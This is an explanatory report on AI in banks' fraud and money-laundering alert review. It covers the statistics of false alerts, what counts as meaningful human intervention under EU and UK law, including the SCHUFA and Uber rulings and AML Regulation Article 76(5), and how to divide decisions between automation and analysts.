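# Human oversight of AI in fraud and financial-crime review: what assurance of analyst decisions requires

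## How transactions are checked and alerts reviewed

Banks and payment firms check their customers' transactions for fraud, money laundering (moving criminal money through accounts to hide its origin), terrorist financing, and breaches of sanctions (legal bans on dealing with named people, companies or countries). Specialists use "transaction screening" to mean checking a payment before it goes through, mainly against sanctions lists, and "transaction monitoring" to mean the later search for signs of laundering or terrorist financing. In everyday speech, "transaction screening" covers all of these checks. The duty to monitor transactions and report suspicions comes from the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose members turn them into national law.

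Software checks transactions first at almost every firm of any size. It flags transactions and customers that need review, and each flag is called an alert. Traditionally, a person then read the alert and decided what to do. AI is now used in both steps. Models raise alerts, close some of them before anyone looks, collect evidence on others and write up the result. Whether a bank, its supervisor or its customers can rely on the resulting decisions depends on who or what made them, how often they are wrong, and whether anyone can find out.

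### One customer and one payment

In an invented example, a small company that imports furniture opens a business account. Some months later, it sends €40,000 to a supplier abroad. During those months, about sixty individuals also pay it a few hundred euros each, and most of that money leaves the account within a day.

The bank checks the company's name against sanctions lists before any money moves. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, for example, requires this check for new customers, for payments, and for existing customers whenever new names go on the lists (HKMA, 2018). If the system finds a possible match on the €40,000 payment, the bank holds the payment until someone has ruled the match out. If the match is true, the bank freezes the money. True matches are very rare. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by Britain's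 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 98% of the firms that screened had not identified a true match on a payment since 2022.

Rare matches are easy to dismiss, and the FCA found that poor handling of alerts had led firms to dismiss true ones. Firms can also miss a match when someone is sanctioned after a payment has been screened. In one FCA case, a retail bank screened an outgoing payment, which bounced back shortly after the person behind it was sanctioned. The return notice carried too little information, staff handled the alert badly, and nobody screened the payment again, so the bank returned the money to the sender instead of freezing it. A later monitoring alert revealed the mistake.

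Fraud scoring happens in the same few moments. A model compares the payment with data on the customer, the device and the payee, and produces a score. The bank then releases the payment, asks the customer to confirm it, or holds it. One large bank in Hong Kong uses its fraud controls to freeze funds in near real time, according to the HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). An instant payment reaches the payee within seconds, so a person can review it before it leaves only if the system has already stopped it. Banks and police in Hong Kong caught more than 3,600 fraud cases in 2025 through real-time monitoring and early intervention, twice as many as the year before, according to the *Banking Stability* chapter of the HKMA's annual report. They intervened in only 8.5% of cases, up from 4.2%.

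The importer's payment passes both checks. Transaction monitoring comes later and is slower by design. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which drew on 63 interviews, reports that banks' payment systems usually send transactions to the monitoring platform in daily, weekly or monthly batches, after the event. Only a small but growing number of financial technology firms stopped payments for investigation in real time. So the pattern in the importer's account, many small credits from strangers passed on quickly, may set off an alert weeks after it began. By then the money has gone, but the bank still has to decide what sort of customer the importer is.

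As Redhead described it, three levels of staff share that decision in the largest firms. Level 1 staff remove the obvious false positives, which are alerts on legitimate activity. Level 2 staff assess whether there are real grounds for concern, and may question the customer or another bank. Level 3 staff, usually the most experienced, investigate at length and can recommend a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a firm files with the state's financial intelligence unit when it suspects crime. Staff at any level can close the case. Levels 1 and 2 have the most staff and the fewest tools, often only the internal customer file and the internet. Firms often place these two levels in another country.

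Suppose Level 1 cannot explain the sixty payers, Level 2 asks for invoices and gets none, and Level 3 recommends a report. Dutch banks must file one when they cannot reasonably rule out money laundering or terrorist financing, so a SAR records an unresolved doubt and does not establish guilt. The financial intelligence unit adds what it knows and decides whether to involve the police. Meanwhile, the bank decides whether to review the customer more closely, hold payments or close the account. Reporting deadlines vary. More than half of the countries in Redhead's sample required the report immediately or soon after the firm formed its suspicion, and a sizeable minority allowed longer.

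An alert's recorded outcome, called its disposition, is either closure as harmless or escalation for further investigation. More people read an escalated alert as it moves up through the bank and then outside it. Usually nobody reads a closed alert again, and if the closure was wrong, nothing in the ordinary course of business will reveal the mistake.

### Where AI enters

AI can raise alerts, sort existing alerts, gather evidence, or draft the case. The first two are easy to confuse because the same kind of model can do either. Dutch banks explain the difference in the Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*.

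A model that generates alerts gives every customer in its scope a risk score and raises an alert on those above a threshold. It works independently of the old rules, such as one that flags any cash deposit over €10,000, and can find activity they miss because it weighs many features of an account together. Some of these models learn from past cases that analysts judged suspicious. Others have no such examples and flag behaviour that is merely unusual, so they may detect new kinds of crime but also produce more false positives.

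A triage model scores alerts that the rules have already raised. The bank trains it on past alerts with known outcomes, and the model estimates how likely each new alert is to be a true hit. In automatic closure, the bank closes alerts below a chosen probability without anyone reading them. A triage model can save a great deal of work, but it cannot find cases that the rules did not flag. It can therefore only reduce the number of criminals caught or leave it unchanged, unless analysts make good use of the time they save.

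A triage model also changes the grounds for closing an alert. An analyst who closes one writes down a reason, such as that the customer sold a car. According to the Dutch Banking Association, the model relies on a statistical argument that the risk of such an alert ending in a SAR is below a set level. That argument may be sound, but it concerns alerts of that kind and is only as good as the past outcomes behind it. The association concedes that there is no gold standard for those outcomes. A bank can train the model on internal escalations, SARs or closed accounts, but all three record what staff decided at the time, including their mistakes.

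The association also stresses that analysts, not automated systems, currently make the decision to file a SAR. That is true of filing, but closing an alert is a decision not to file, and no analyst makes that decision when a triage model closes alerts below its threshold. Staff check a random sample of these closures afterwards.

Analysts used to spend much of their day gathering evidence by opening the customer file, tracing who paid whom and searching the web for the company's directors. Network software now draws the links between accounts. One bank in the HKMA's report uses generative AI to summarise the signs of laundering, put findings in context and add to outside research. Another has a trial version of an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, for producing investigation reports.

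The same systems can also draft the case narrative or the report itself. The HKMA planned workshops on compiling suspicious transaction reports with generative AI, according to the law firm newsletter HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup 21 Nov 2025* (2025). In the importer's case, the Level 3 investigator might open a finished draft that already lists the sixty payers and includes a conclusion. The investigator would still make the decision, but would base it on material the system had selected.

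### Two errors and a base rate

A detection system can flag a customer who has done nothing suspicious, which is a false positive, or fail to flag one who has, which is a missed case. A case is also missed when a person or an automated system wrongly closes an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that deserved investigation, and recall is the share of all cases deserving investigation that the system caught. Lowering the alert threshold normally raises recall and lowers precision, so a bank has to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

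The choice is harder than it looks because crime is rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are behaving suspiciously. Its model flags 90% of the suspicious customers (its recall) and mistakenly flags 2% of the innocent ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not suspicious | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

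Of some 20,900 alerts, 900 are true. Precision is 4.3%: an analyst reads about 23 alerts to find one that mattered. In general, with p for the share of customers who are suspicious, r for recall and f for the share of innocent customers flagged,

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Because p is so small, precision depends mainly on f. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving f to 1% would raise it to 8.3%. For half of all alerts to be true, the model could flag no more than about one innocent customer in 1,100. Overall accuracy is useless as a measure here because a model that never raised an alert would classify about 99.9% of customers correctly, compared with about 98% for the model in the table.

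The phrase "false-positive rate" is confusing because it has two meanings. In the example, it means the share of innocent customers flagged, which is 2%. People in the industry usually mean the share of alerts that prove false, which is almost 96% in the same example. Redhead's figures for rule-based monitoring use the industry meaning. Roughly 70% to 95% of alerts were false, and between 2% and 10% led to a report. He warned that such data were hard to collect, and they are now more than five years old, but the example shows that a fairly capable model can produce a similar share of false alerts.

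Suppose a triage model, again with invented numbers, closes half of the false alerts and mistakenly closes 2% of the true ones. This reduces the alerts analysts must review from 20,880 to 10,872 and almost doubles precision, to 8.1%, but the roughly 10,000 closed alerts include 18 true cases. If analysts then wrongly close a tenth of the true cases that reach them, the recall of the whole chain is the product of the recall at each stage, 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 79%. The chain therefore misses about one suspicious customer in five, even though no single stage misses more than a tenth of those that reach it.

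A real bank never sees the complete table. It can measure precision by counting how many alerts proved worth investigating, but it cannot count the 100 suspicious customers who set off no alert. The Dutch Banking Association explains that once a model is in use, banks have to estimate recall, for instance by investigating a sample of customers who scored below the threshold. During development, a bank can test a new model against the SARs it filed in the past. This is useful, but it measures agreement with earlier analysts and rules, so it cannot reveal what both overlooked. Recall also counts every missed case equally, whether it involved a student lending out a bank account or the treasurer of a trafficking ring. The association therefore wants banks to look at the severity of what they missed as well as the percentage.

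### How far AI has spread

Hong Kong publishes unusually detailed figures because its supervisor, the HKMA, is pressing banks to adopt AI. After a request from the HKMA in September 2024, 48 institutions studied whether AI could improve their monitoring. According to the HKMA's annual report for 2025, more than 30% of banks with significant operations in the city already used AI in transaction monitoring, and banks' plans would raise that share above 80% within two years. *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), an HKMA circular dated 22 June, announced a workshop on AI agents for the next day and described a growing number of banks rebuilding their monitoring from end to end.

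The HKMA found in its June 2026 report that banks mainly use AI to summarise cases, triage alerts, draft narratives and speed up workflow. Few banks described their systems as supporting decisions, and even fewer ran autonomous agents in the core of detection. The regulator wants banks to go further, using agents that work beside investigators under supervision, test hypotheses and look for hidden links.

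The report includes figures from a global bank that built a risk-scoring platform with a cloud provider and monitors over one billion transactions a month. False positives fell by 60%, the bank detected two to four times as much suspicious activity, and investigations took about half the time. It filed more than 137,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) worldwide in 2025.

The bank supplied these results itself, and the HKMA published them in a document meant to encourage other banks, without a baseline or an explanation of how they were measured. They may well be right. If 60% refers to the number of false alerts, the same cut in the worked example above would leave about 8,000 false alerts beside 900 true ones, so nine in ten alerts would still be false. If the new system finds four times as much suspicious activity among the same customers, judged by the same standard, then the old one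 caught at most a quarter of what was there. Either the earlier controls were very weak or the standard for "suspicious" changed along with the technology, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The 137,000 reports are a measure of the bank's activity, and the HKMA itself writes that success will be defined by effectiveness, not the volume of reporting.

The report gives somewhat more evidence from a second bank, which looks for companies that move money for criminals. Its model rated 42% of customers as high risk where the rules had rated them medium. The bank escalated 70% of those customers for investigation and ended its relationship with 40%, though the wording does not make clear whether this means 40% of everyone re-rated or only of those investigated. People at this bank did review the model's choices and often agreed with them. The bank does not report how many of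 the customers the model left alone deserved the same treatment.

### What assurance means

Assurance is evidence that the decisions are good enough, and someone outside the process must be able to examine it. A bank's statement that its model works well is not assurance if nobody else can check the basis for it. The evidence has to cover closed alerts as well as reported ones, since the missed cases are among the closed alerts and the customers who never set off an alert. The bank also has to set the standard for "good enough" before it sees the results. The Dutch Banking Association calls a target of missing no SARs unrealistic and asks each bank to decide how much missed suspicious behaviour it will accept. That is sensible, since no system catches everything, but if a bank both sets the tolerance and measures itself against it, someone else needs to review the tolerance and the measurement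 together.

Banks organise this outside review in three lines of defence. The first line, the business and its operations, runs the controls day to day. The second, compliance and risk management, sets policy and monitors the first. The third, internal audit, examines both.

Alert review doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Redhead found that monitoring teams mostly sit in the second line although their work is operational, and that some banks have the first line read alerts first and the second line decide whether to report. A compliance department that handles alerts while also overseeing how well the bank handles them can check its own work only partly independently. AI adds a model, its developers and often an outside vendor, and someone in one of the lines has to answer for the alerts the model closes. According to the HKMA's figures, more than half of financial institutions have AI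 in their risk functions, and fewer than a third have model governance that fully connects the lines of defence.

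## When a decision counts as made by a human

Banks usually describe the AI in alert review as advisory, meaning that it recommends an outcome and a person decides. Whether a person decided a particular case depends on what they were able to do and what they did. It helps to distinguish four terms. A score is a number, such as a 0.97 probability that an alert is a true hit. A recommendation is a proposed outcome, such as "escalate". A decision settles the outcome. An approval is a person's recorded consent to an outcome that someone or something else proposed.

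An approval is a human decision if the person weighed the case, but not if they only signed off on an outcome the system had already settled. In automatic closure, an alert that scores below a threshold is closed with no further step. The managers who chose the threshold made a human decision about alerts in general, but not about any particular alert below it.

### The conditions for meaningful human intervention

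European law uses the phrase "meaningful human intervention" for review substantial enough that the decision counts as made by a human. Data protection authorities explained what this requires in guidelines they last revised in 2018. Metikoš (2023) summarizes the core of those guidelines in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law. The intervention must be more than symbolic, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that this person must consider all the relevant data.

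The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has since gone further. Its draft guidance of March 2025 required assessors to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The AP announced the finished guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), with loan applications among its examples.

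A decision on an alert counts as made by a human when the reviewer meets five conditions in that case: authority, competence, access to the evidence, time, and a real possibility of a different outcome. An expert with full authority but only ten seconds to review the alert does not meet all five, and neither does a novice with all day.

An analyst needs as much authority to reject the model's classification as to accept it. If an analyst can accept a "suspicious" classification alone but needs a supervisor's consent to reject it, the analyst only has authority to agree. The analyst also needs to be competent, which means knowing enough about money laundering, and about what information the model lacks, to have a reason for disagreeing with the classification.

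To decide a case, an analyst needs the transactions, the customer file and any answers the customer has given. An explanation of the model's score is easily confused with access to this evidence. The Dutch Banking Association illustrates what an analyst might see on the screen: a score of 0.97, with 80% of it attributed to total cash paid in over three months, 15% to round amounts and 3% to cash withdrawn. This is useful for understanding why the model flagged the customer, but it doesn't help the analyst decide whether the cash came from a market stall or a drug dealer. An analyst who sees nothing else can only agree with the model or guess.

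How much time a reviewer needs depends on how much evidence there is. The hardest condition to show is that the outcome could have been different. If reviewers have approved 20,000 recommendations in a row, a supervisor cannot tell from the count alone whether the recommendations were all sound or the reviewers had stopped deciding. Finding out requires testing whether reviewers notice errors in recommendations that contain them.

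### When a score is already the decision

The EU's general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. Where a firm relies on contract or consent, the person still has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

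Article 22 protects people, not companies. If the furniture importer is a limited company, it has no claim under this article, but a sole trader with the same sixty payers does.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and supplied the score to lenders. A loan applicant whom a bank had turned down sought information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The EU court also reasoned that if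 only the bank counted as the decision-maker, the applicant would have no Article 22 rights against SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

According to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, a decision counts as automated if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human takes the final step.

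Not every alert is a decision. In its advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law authorising it, so long as the selection leads to an assessment with meaningful human intervention. They must also examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The advice concerns government, but the same reasoning applies to a bank whose model only selects customers for genuine human review.

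The difficult case is an AI alert that analysts nearly always follow. Suppose a system looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, and recommends closing the accounts it finds. Analysts review every recommendation and accept 97 in 100. This looks like SCHUFA, because a bad score almost always leads to a bad outcome. But the model may be accurate, and the ruling does not forbid a person to agree with an accurate score. Whether a person made the decision depends on the part the score played in the agreement. One practical test is to remove the score from the file and read the reasons that remain. The analyst had their own grounds if they wrote that eleven strangers paid in money, that the customer withdrew it within the hour and that the customer could not say who the strangers were, but the model made the decision if they wrote only "high mule score,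 confirmed".

Agreement rates are even less informative for alerts that the system recommends closing, since most alerts are harmless. Suppose an AI agent recommends closing 95 alerts in 100, and an analyst closes 95 at random without reading any. They will still agree about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). SCHUFA is of little use here, because closing an alert as harmless does the customer no harm and Article 22 therefore rarely applies. A wrongly closed alert may hurt the victims of the crime, but they have no rights under this article.

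Under SCHUFA, a vendor that calculates mule scores on its own account and sells them to many banks may itself be making automated decisions about people who have never heard of it.

The law may become less strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the new text would make clear that a firm may make a decision solely by automated means even if a human could have made it.

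### The Uber drivers

The facts of a dispute between Uber and some of its drivers closely resemble alert review. Fraud software applying dozens of rules raised a signal, a specialised team investigated it, and the company permanently closed the driver's account. Four drivers argued that the software had actually made the decision.

Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its staff investigated each signal under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention and ruled against the drivers.

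On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of the four drivers. Uber still relied on its two-person procedure, carried out by a team in Kraków, but the judges asked what the two people had contributed. Turner (2023) quotes their finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures of drivers whom staff had contacted between a first block and a final decision. BDK Advokati report that the judges saw no sign that Uber had given these three drivers a chance to explain their side. The fourth driver, whom Uber had interviewed before closing the account, lost, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened in that case.

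The court found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków staff were competent and had the power to affect decisions. It did not find that they lacked either. For a bank, the more useful lesson is this failure of proof. A procedure that requires two signatures doesn't show how a particular case was reviewed. For that, the firm needs a record of what the reviewers looked at and how it influenced the outcome. The ruling does not make an interview compulsory for every account closure, but the interview was good evidence of human involvement, and Uber had nothing comparable for the other three.

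The appeal also concerned the right to an explanation under the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. As Metikoš reads the judgments in this case and two related ones, the companies had to disclose the factors they took into account and their respective weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets might justify withholding some details but not everything. Uber did not comply in time, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

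The court confined the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when an algorithm largely produced the decision and a human signed it at the end. The objection is strong because, on the court's reading, a firm that proves a human took part defeats both the claim under Article 22 and the claim to an explanation. A customer whose case a person reviewed may therefore learn less than one whose case nobody read. Austria's data protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020.

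In August 2026, the Dutch AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers' accounts, after a separate complaint by French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated in the case, lists temporary deactivation on suspicion of fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. The authority found no human intervention in any of these decisions, and drivers could earn nothing from the platform while their accounts were blocked. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022.

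Uber has appealed. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, it maintains that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that no driver permanently lost an account over fraud without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivation of any kind. The suspensions matter most for banks, because Uber defends them as short and followed by human review, while the authority treated them as decisions in their own right. If the authority's view survives the appeal, a bank that blocks an account automatically cannot assume that a review the next day makes the block a human decision.

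### Article 76(5), clause by clause

From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will apply directly to banks, payment firms and many other businesses. It supplements the GDPR, so a bank will have to comply with both, as Nonnemann notes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. Its rule on automated decisions is in Article 76(5), printed in the European Union's *Processing of personal data* (2024).

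The paragraph opens by permitting firms to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, including profiling, or from processes "involving AI systems". This is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision that an analyst makes with the help of an AI-written case summary results from a process involving AI, so the conditions apply to it too.

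Clause (a) limits the systems to data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which deals with customer due diligence (identifying customers, understanding what they want the account for and monitoring what they do with it). Account transactions clearly qualify. It is less clear that a bank could add browsing data it has bought, or device data its fraud team collected for another purpose, and the bank would have to show that it obtained such data as part of due diligence. The paragraph before it in the regulation also bans commercial use of personal data processed under the regulation, so a bank may not pass its laundering scores to its marketing department.

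Clause (b) lists the decisions that need meaningful human intervention "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. They are decisions to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer; to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction; and to increase or decrease the extent of due diligence.

Read literally, the list covers accepting a customer as well as refusing one, so both require meaningful human intervention. This is awkward for any payment firm that opens accounts in minutes with no employee involved. The list also covers risk ratings whenever a new rating changes how closely the bank examines the customer. In the EU, the Hong Kong bank whose model moved 42% of customers from medium to high risk would need meaningful human intervention in each move that led to extra checks.

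The list omits two decisions central to alert review, closing an alert and filing a SAR. Under clause (b), a bank may let a model close alerts on its own, and nothing in the clause stops the bank from automating SAR filing. Closing an alert probably doesn't count as a decision to maintain the relationship, even though the customer stays. If it did, every payment a bank lets through would count too, and the drafters would have had little need for a list. Until supervisors or courts rule on the point, it is safer to say that the clause permits automatic closure but that no human made the decision.

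Blocking a payment is also mostly outside the list. An occasional transaction is one carried out for someone with no continuing relationship with the firm, such as a person sending cash abroad from a shop counter. The importer's €40,000 payment is not an occasional transaction, because the importer is paying from its own account with the firm.

The Dutch Banking Association paraphrases the rule more broadly, as requiring meaningful human intervention in any decision produced by automated processes. Its examples include profiling and blocking transactions, neither of which clause (b) lists. Under the paraphrase, a bank could not stop a suspicious payment overnight unless an employee was there to confirm the decision. Clause (b) does not require that confirmation. A bank that follows the paraphrase is being cautious, but anyone who cites it as the legal requirement will overstate the protection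 customers have.

Clause (c) allows the customer to obtain an explanation of the decision and to challenge it. Unlike clause (b), it has no list, so it appears to cover any decision that the paragraph permits, including a blocked payment. The paragraph also covers processes that merely involve AI, so a customer keeps the right to an explanation of an anti-money-laundering decision even if a human took part. This closes the gap that Metikoš found in the Amsterdam judgments.

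Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are the one exception. A bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them, because a launderer who knew would move the money. According to the regulation's preamble, which the Dutch Banking Association quotes, the customer can instead ask the data protection authority to check whether the processing was lawful, and can go to court. The authority should be able to confirm that it has checked and give the result without disclosing the report.

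How much the bank can explain to a customer depends on the case. If it closes the importer's account after filing a SAR, it can still explain that it asked for invoices and received none. If everything it knows came from the investigation behind the report, it may have little it can tell the customer, who cannot do much to challenge undisclosed reasons. An outside reviewer can then check the decision in ways the customer cannot.

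### The AI Act does not treat all of these systems as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes its heavier duties, including human oversight, on systems whose intended purpose appears in a list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, describe that list as exhaustive. Vendors and commentators often claim that AI for fraud detection or anti-money-laundering is "high-risk" under the act, but as a general statement this is wrong.

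The entry closest to banking covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and it expressly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. No entry covers a bank's monitoring for money laundering, as the Dutch Banking Association also notes. The law enforcement entries cover systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. According to the draft guidelines, "on behalf of" is meant to cover private firms to which a public authority outsources its work. A bank that monitors its own customers because the law requires it to is not doing outsourced work for an authority.

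A system can still fall within the list because of its other uses. If a bank uses its fraud score to help decide who gets a loan, the score becomes part of evaluating creditworthiness. The Commission's draft treats linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate. A bank therefore cannot avoid the classification by splitting a lending system into modules and labelling one of them "fraud".

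According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list, and a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human review. The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose before anyone has used it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies depending on how a decision about a particular person was made. So a monitoring system can fall outside the high-risk category and still produce decisions that need a human under the GDPR or Article 76(5).

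### The United Kingdom

British law now differs from EU law on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The new articles generally permit significant automated decisions, which Article 22 prohibited with some exceptions, but set tighter limits on those based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

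Under the act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This is similar to the approach in SCHUFA, a ruling that came after Brexit and does not bind British courts. When a firm takes a significant decision by automated means alone, it must inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

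The same act created a simplified legal ground for using personal data, called recognised legitimate interests, which includes crime prevention. A firm that relies on this ground, even in part, may not take a significant decision by automated means alone. A British bank that wants to block accounts automatically must therefore rely entirely on another ground, such as a legal obligation.

### Four cases

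The definition can now be tried on ordinary situations.

When a triage model scores an alert at 0.02 and closes it without any person having access to the evidence or spending time on it, no human has made the decision. Neither Article 76(5) nor Article 22 prohibits this, because the closure is not on the list and does not harm the customer. If staff later pull the alert in a random sample and read it properly, they make a human decision about that alert. The decisions on the thousands of alerts outside the sample are still the model's, however good the sample results are. Sampling is therefore oversight of the model, even if a bank reports it as "human oversight of all closures".

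An analyst who approves a recommended outcome in ten seconds can still have made a real decision. Suppose a payment to a 24-year-old student has matched a sanctioned general born in 1951, and both dates of birth are on the screen. Ten seconds is enough to compare them, and the analyst could as easily have decided the other way if the dates had agreed. Now suppose the system recommends closing an alert on an importer with sixty payers and provides a three-page summary. Most people read about forty words in ten seconds, so the analyst cannot have read the summary or checked it against the transactions, and has approved an outcome that the system decided. No fixed number of seconds therefore separates review from rubber-stamping. But a bank can compare the time its analysts took with the amount they had to read, and it should expect to explain cases where the time seems inconsistent with the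 amount of material.

When a fraud model freezes a payment at two in the morning and an analyst reviews it at nine, there are two decisions. The system alone decides to freeze the payment, and the analyst decides whether to keep the freeze or lift it. Lifting it at nine does not undo harm the delay has already caused, such as the loss of a house purchase because the money did not arrive. Whether Article 22 applies to the night's freeze depends on how seriously it affected the customer. A few hours' delay to one transfer will often fall short of a significant effect, while a block on the whole account, which leaves somebody unable to pay for a hotel or receive wages, is much more like the Uber suspensions. Even then, the bank may have a lawful basis, because a contract or a law can justify an automated block. The bank should record the two decisions separately, since a log that shows only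 "reviewed by analyst, 09:04" omits the automated decision that caused the harm.

The legal requirements are strictest when the bank closes the importer's account. Ending a relationship is on the list in clause (b), which refers to "a customer" without distinguishing people from companies, so the importer seems to have a protection under Article 76(5) that it lacks under Article 22. The person who decides needs the power to keep the account open, and in many banks only a manager or a committee has that power, not the analyst who wrote up the case. If the committee sees only a one-page summary with a recommendation, it has the authority but the analyst has the evidence, so neither meets all the conditions. After the Amsterdam judgment, the bank would also want a record of what it asked the importer, what the importer replied, and what answer would have kept the account open.

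## Dividing decisions between automatic action and human approval

Analysts can give few decisions in alert review the care that closing the importer's account requires. Spending half an hour on each of the 20,880 alerts in the earlier example would take them more than 10,000 hours. A bank therefore has to choose which decisions people make, which the system makes, and what happens to a case that nobody reaches in time.

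### Forms of division

At one extreme, a person decides whether to close or escalate every alert. More review can mean more missed cases, because reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) contains a simulation of security alerts on computer networks, in which an alert leads to action unless an analyst dismisses it. With enough analysts to review 12% of the alerts, the system detected 97.1% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. Reviewing every alert cut the false-alarm rate to 0.7% but also cut detection to 88.5%, because the simulated analysts recognised only nine in ten real attacks and could now dismiss any alert.

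In a bank that closes unread alerts, more review would instead find more cases. So the default for unread alerts matters as much as the number people read.

Under a second arrangement, the system closes some alerts and people decide which of the others to escalate, as with the triage models described earlier. Under a third, the system acts first and people review the action later, as when it freezes a payment overnight. At the other extreme, managers only set score thresholds, maximum amounts and tolerable error rates, and nobody reviews individual cases. Banks already handle most payments this way, since a payment that scores below every threshold goes through without human review.

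Real systems combine these arrangements. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common pattern in fraud control, in which the system automatically approves cases with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends those in between to an analyst.

### Different actions need different rules

A mistake harms different people depending on the action, and some mistakes are much easier to undo than others, so a single threshold for automation would not suit every action.

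| Action | Who bears a mistake | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Victims of the crime | Yes, but it rarely learns of the mistake |
| Escalating an alert | The bank, in analysts' time, and later perhaps the customer | Yes, the next analyst can close it |
| Holding a payment | The customer and the payee | It can release the money but not reverse the effects of delay |
| Releasing an instant payment | The victim of a fraud | Hardly ever |
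| Ending a relationship | The customer | Rarely in full |

Escalation is the easiest of these to automate, because a person sees the case next and can correct any error. The main danger is escalating too many cases. Automatic closure needs an independent way of finding mistakes, since the people harmed don't know the alert existed. An automatic hold makes sense when a payment would otherwise be gone in seconds, provided somebody reviews it soon. Ending a customer relationship is least suited to automation, because it rarely has to happen within minutes, it can leave a business unable to pay its staff, and EU law will require meaningful human intervention.

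Deng's framework sets a separate error limit for each action. For automatic approval, the error is the share of approved transactions that are fraudulent. For automatic blocking, it is the share of blocked transactions that are legitimate. A bank might set the first limit at 2% and the second at 5%, and evidence that supports automatic approval does not justify automatic blocking.

### When a review is worth its cost

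The simplest routing rule sends an alert to a human when the cost of reviewing it is less than the harm the review is likely to prevent, or r < phM. Here r is the cost of a review, p is the probability that the alert is truly suspicious, h is the reviewer's recall, and M is the harm from a missed case.

If the system closes the alert unread, the expected harm is pM. If a person reads it, the bank pays r and still misses the case with probability 1 − h, so the expected cost is r + p(1 − h)M. Review pays when

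r + p(1 − h)M < pM, which simplifies to p > r/(hM).

Suppose a review costs €30, a missed case does €20,000 of harm, and reviewers catch 60% of suspicious cases. Reviewing an alert is then worthwhile if the probability that it is suspicious exceeds 30/(0.6 × 20,000), or 0.25%. If reviewers catch only 30%, this threshold doubles to 0.5%.

A bank with worse reviewers should send them fewer alerts, because each review is less likely to catch suspicious activity. For an alert with a 1% chance of being suspicious, a review yields a net benefit of €90 at the higher recall and €30 at the lower. Improving reviewers' recall may therefore be worth more than adjusting the threshold. Applying the rule also requires a measured value of h, which banks often lack.

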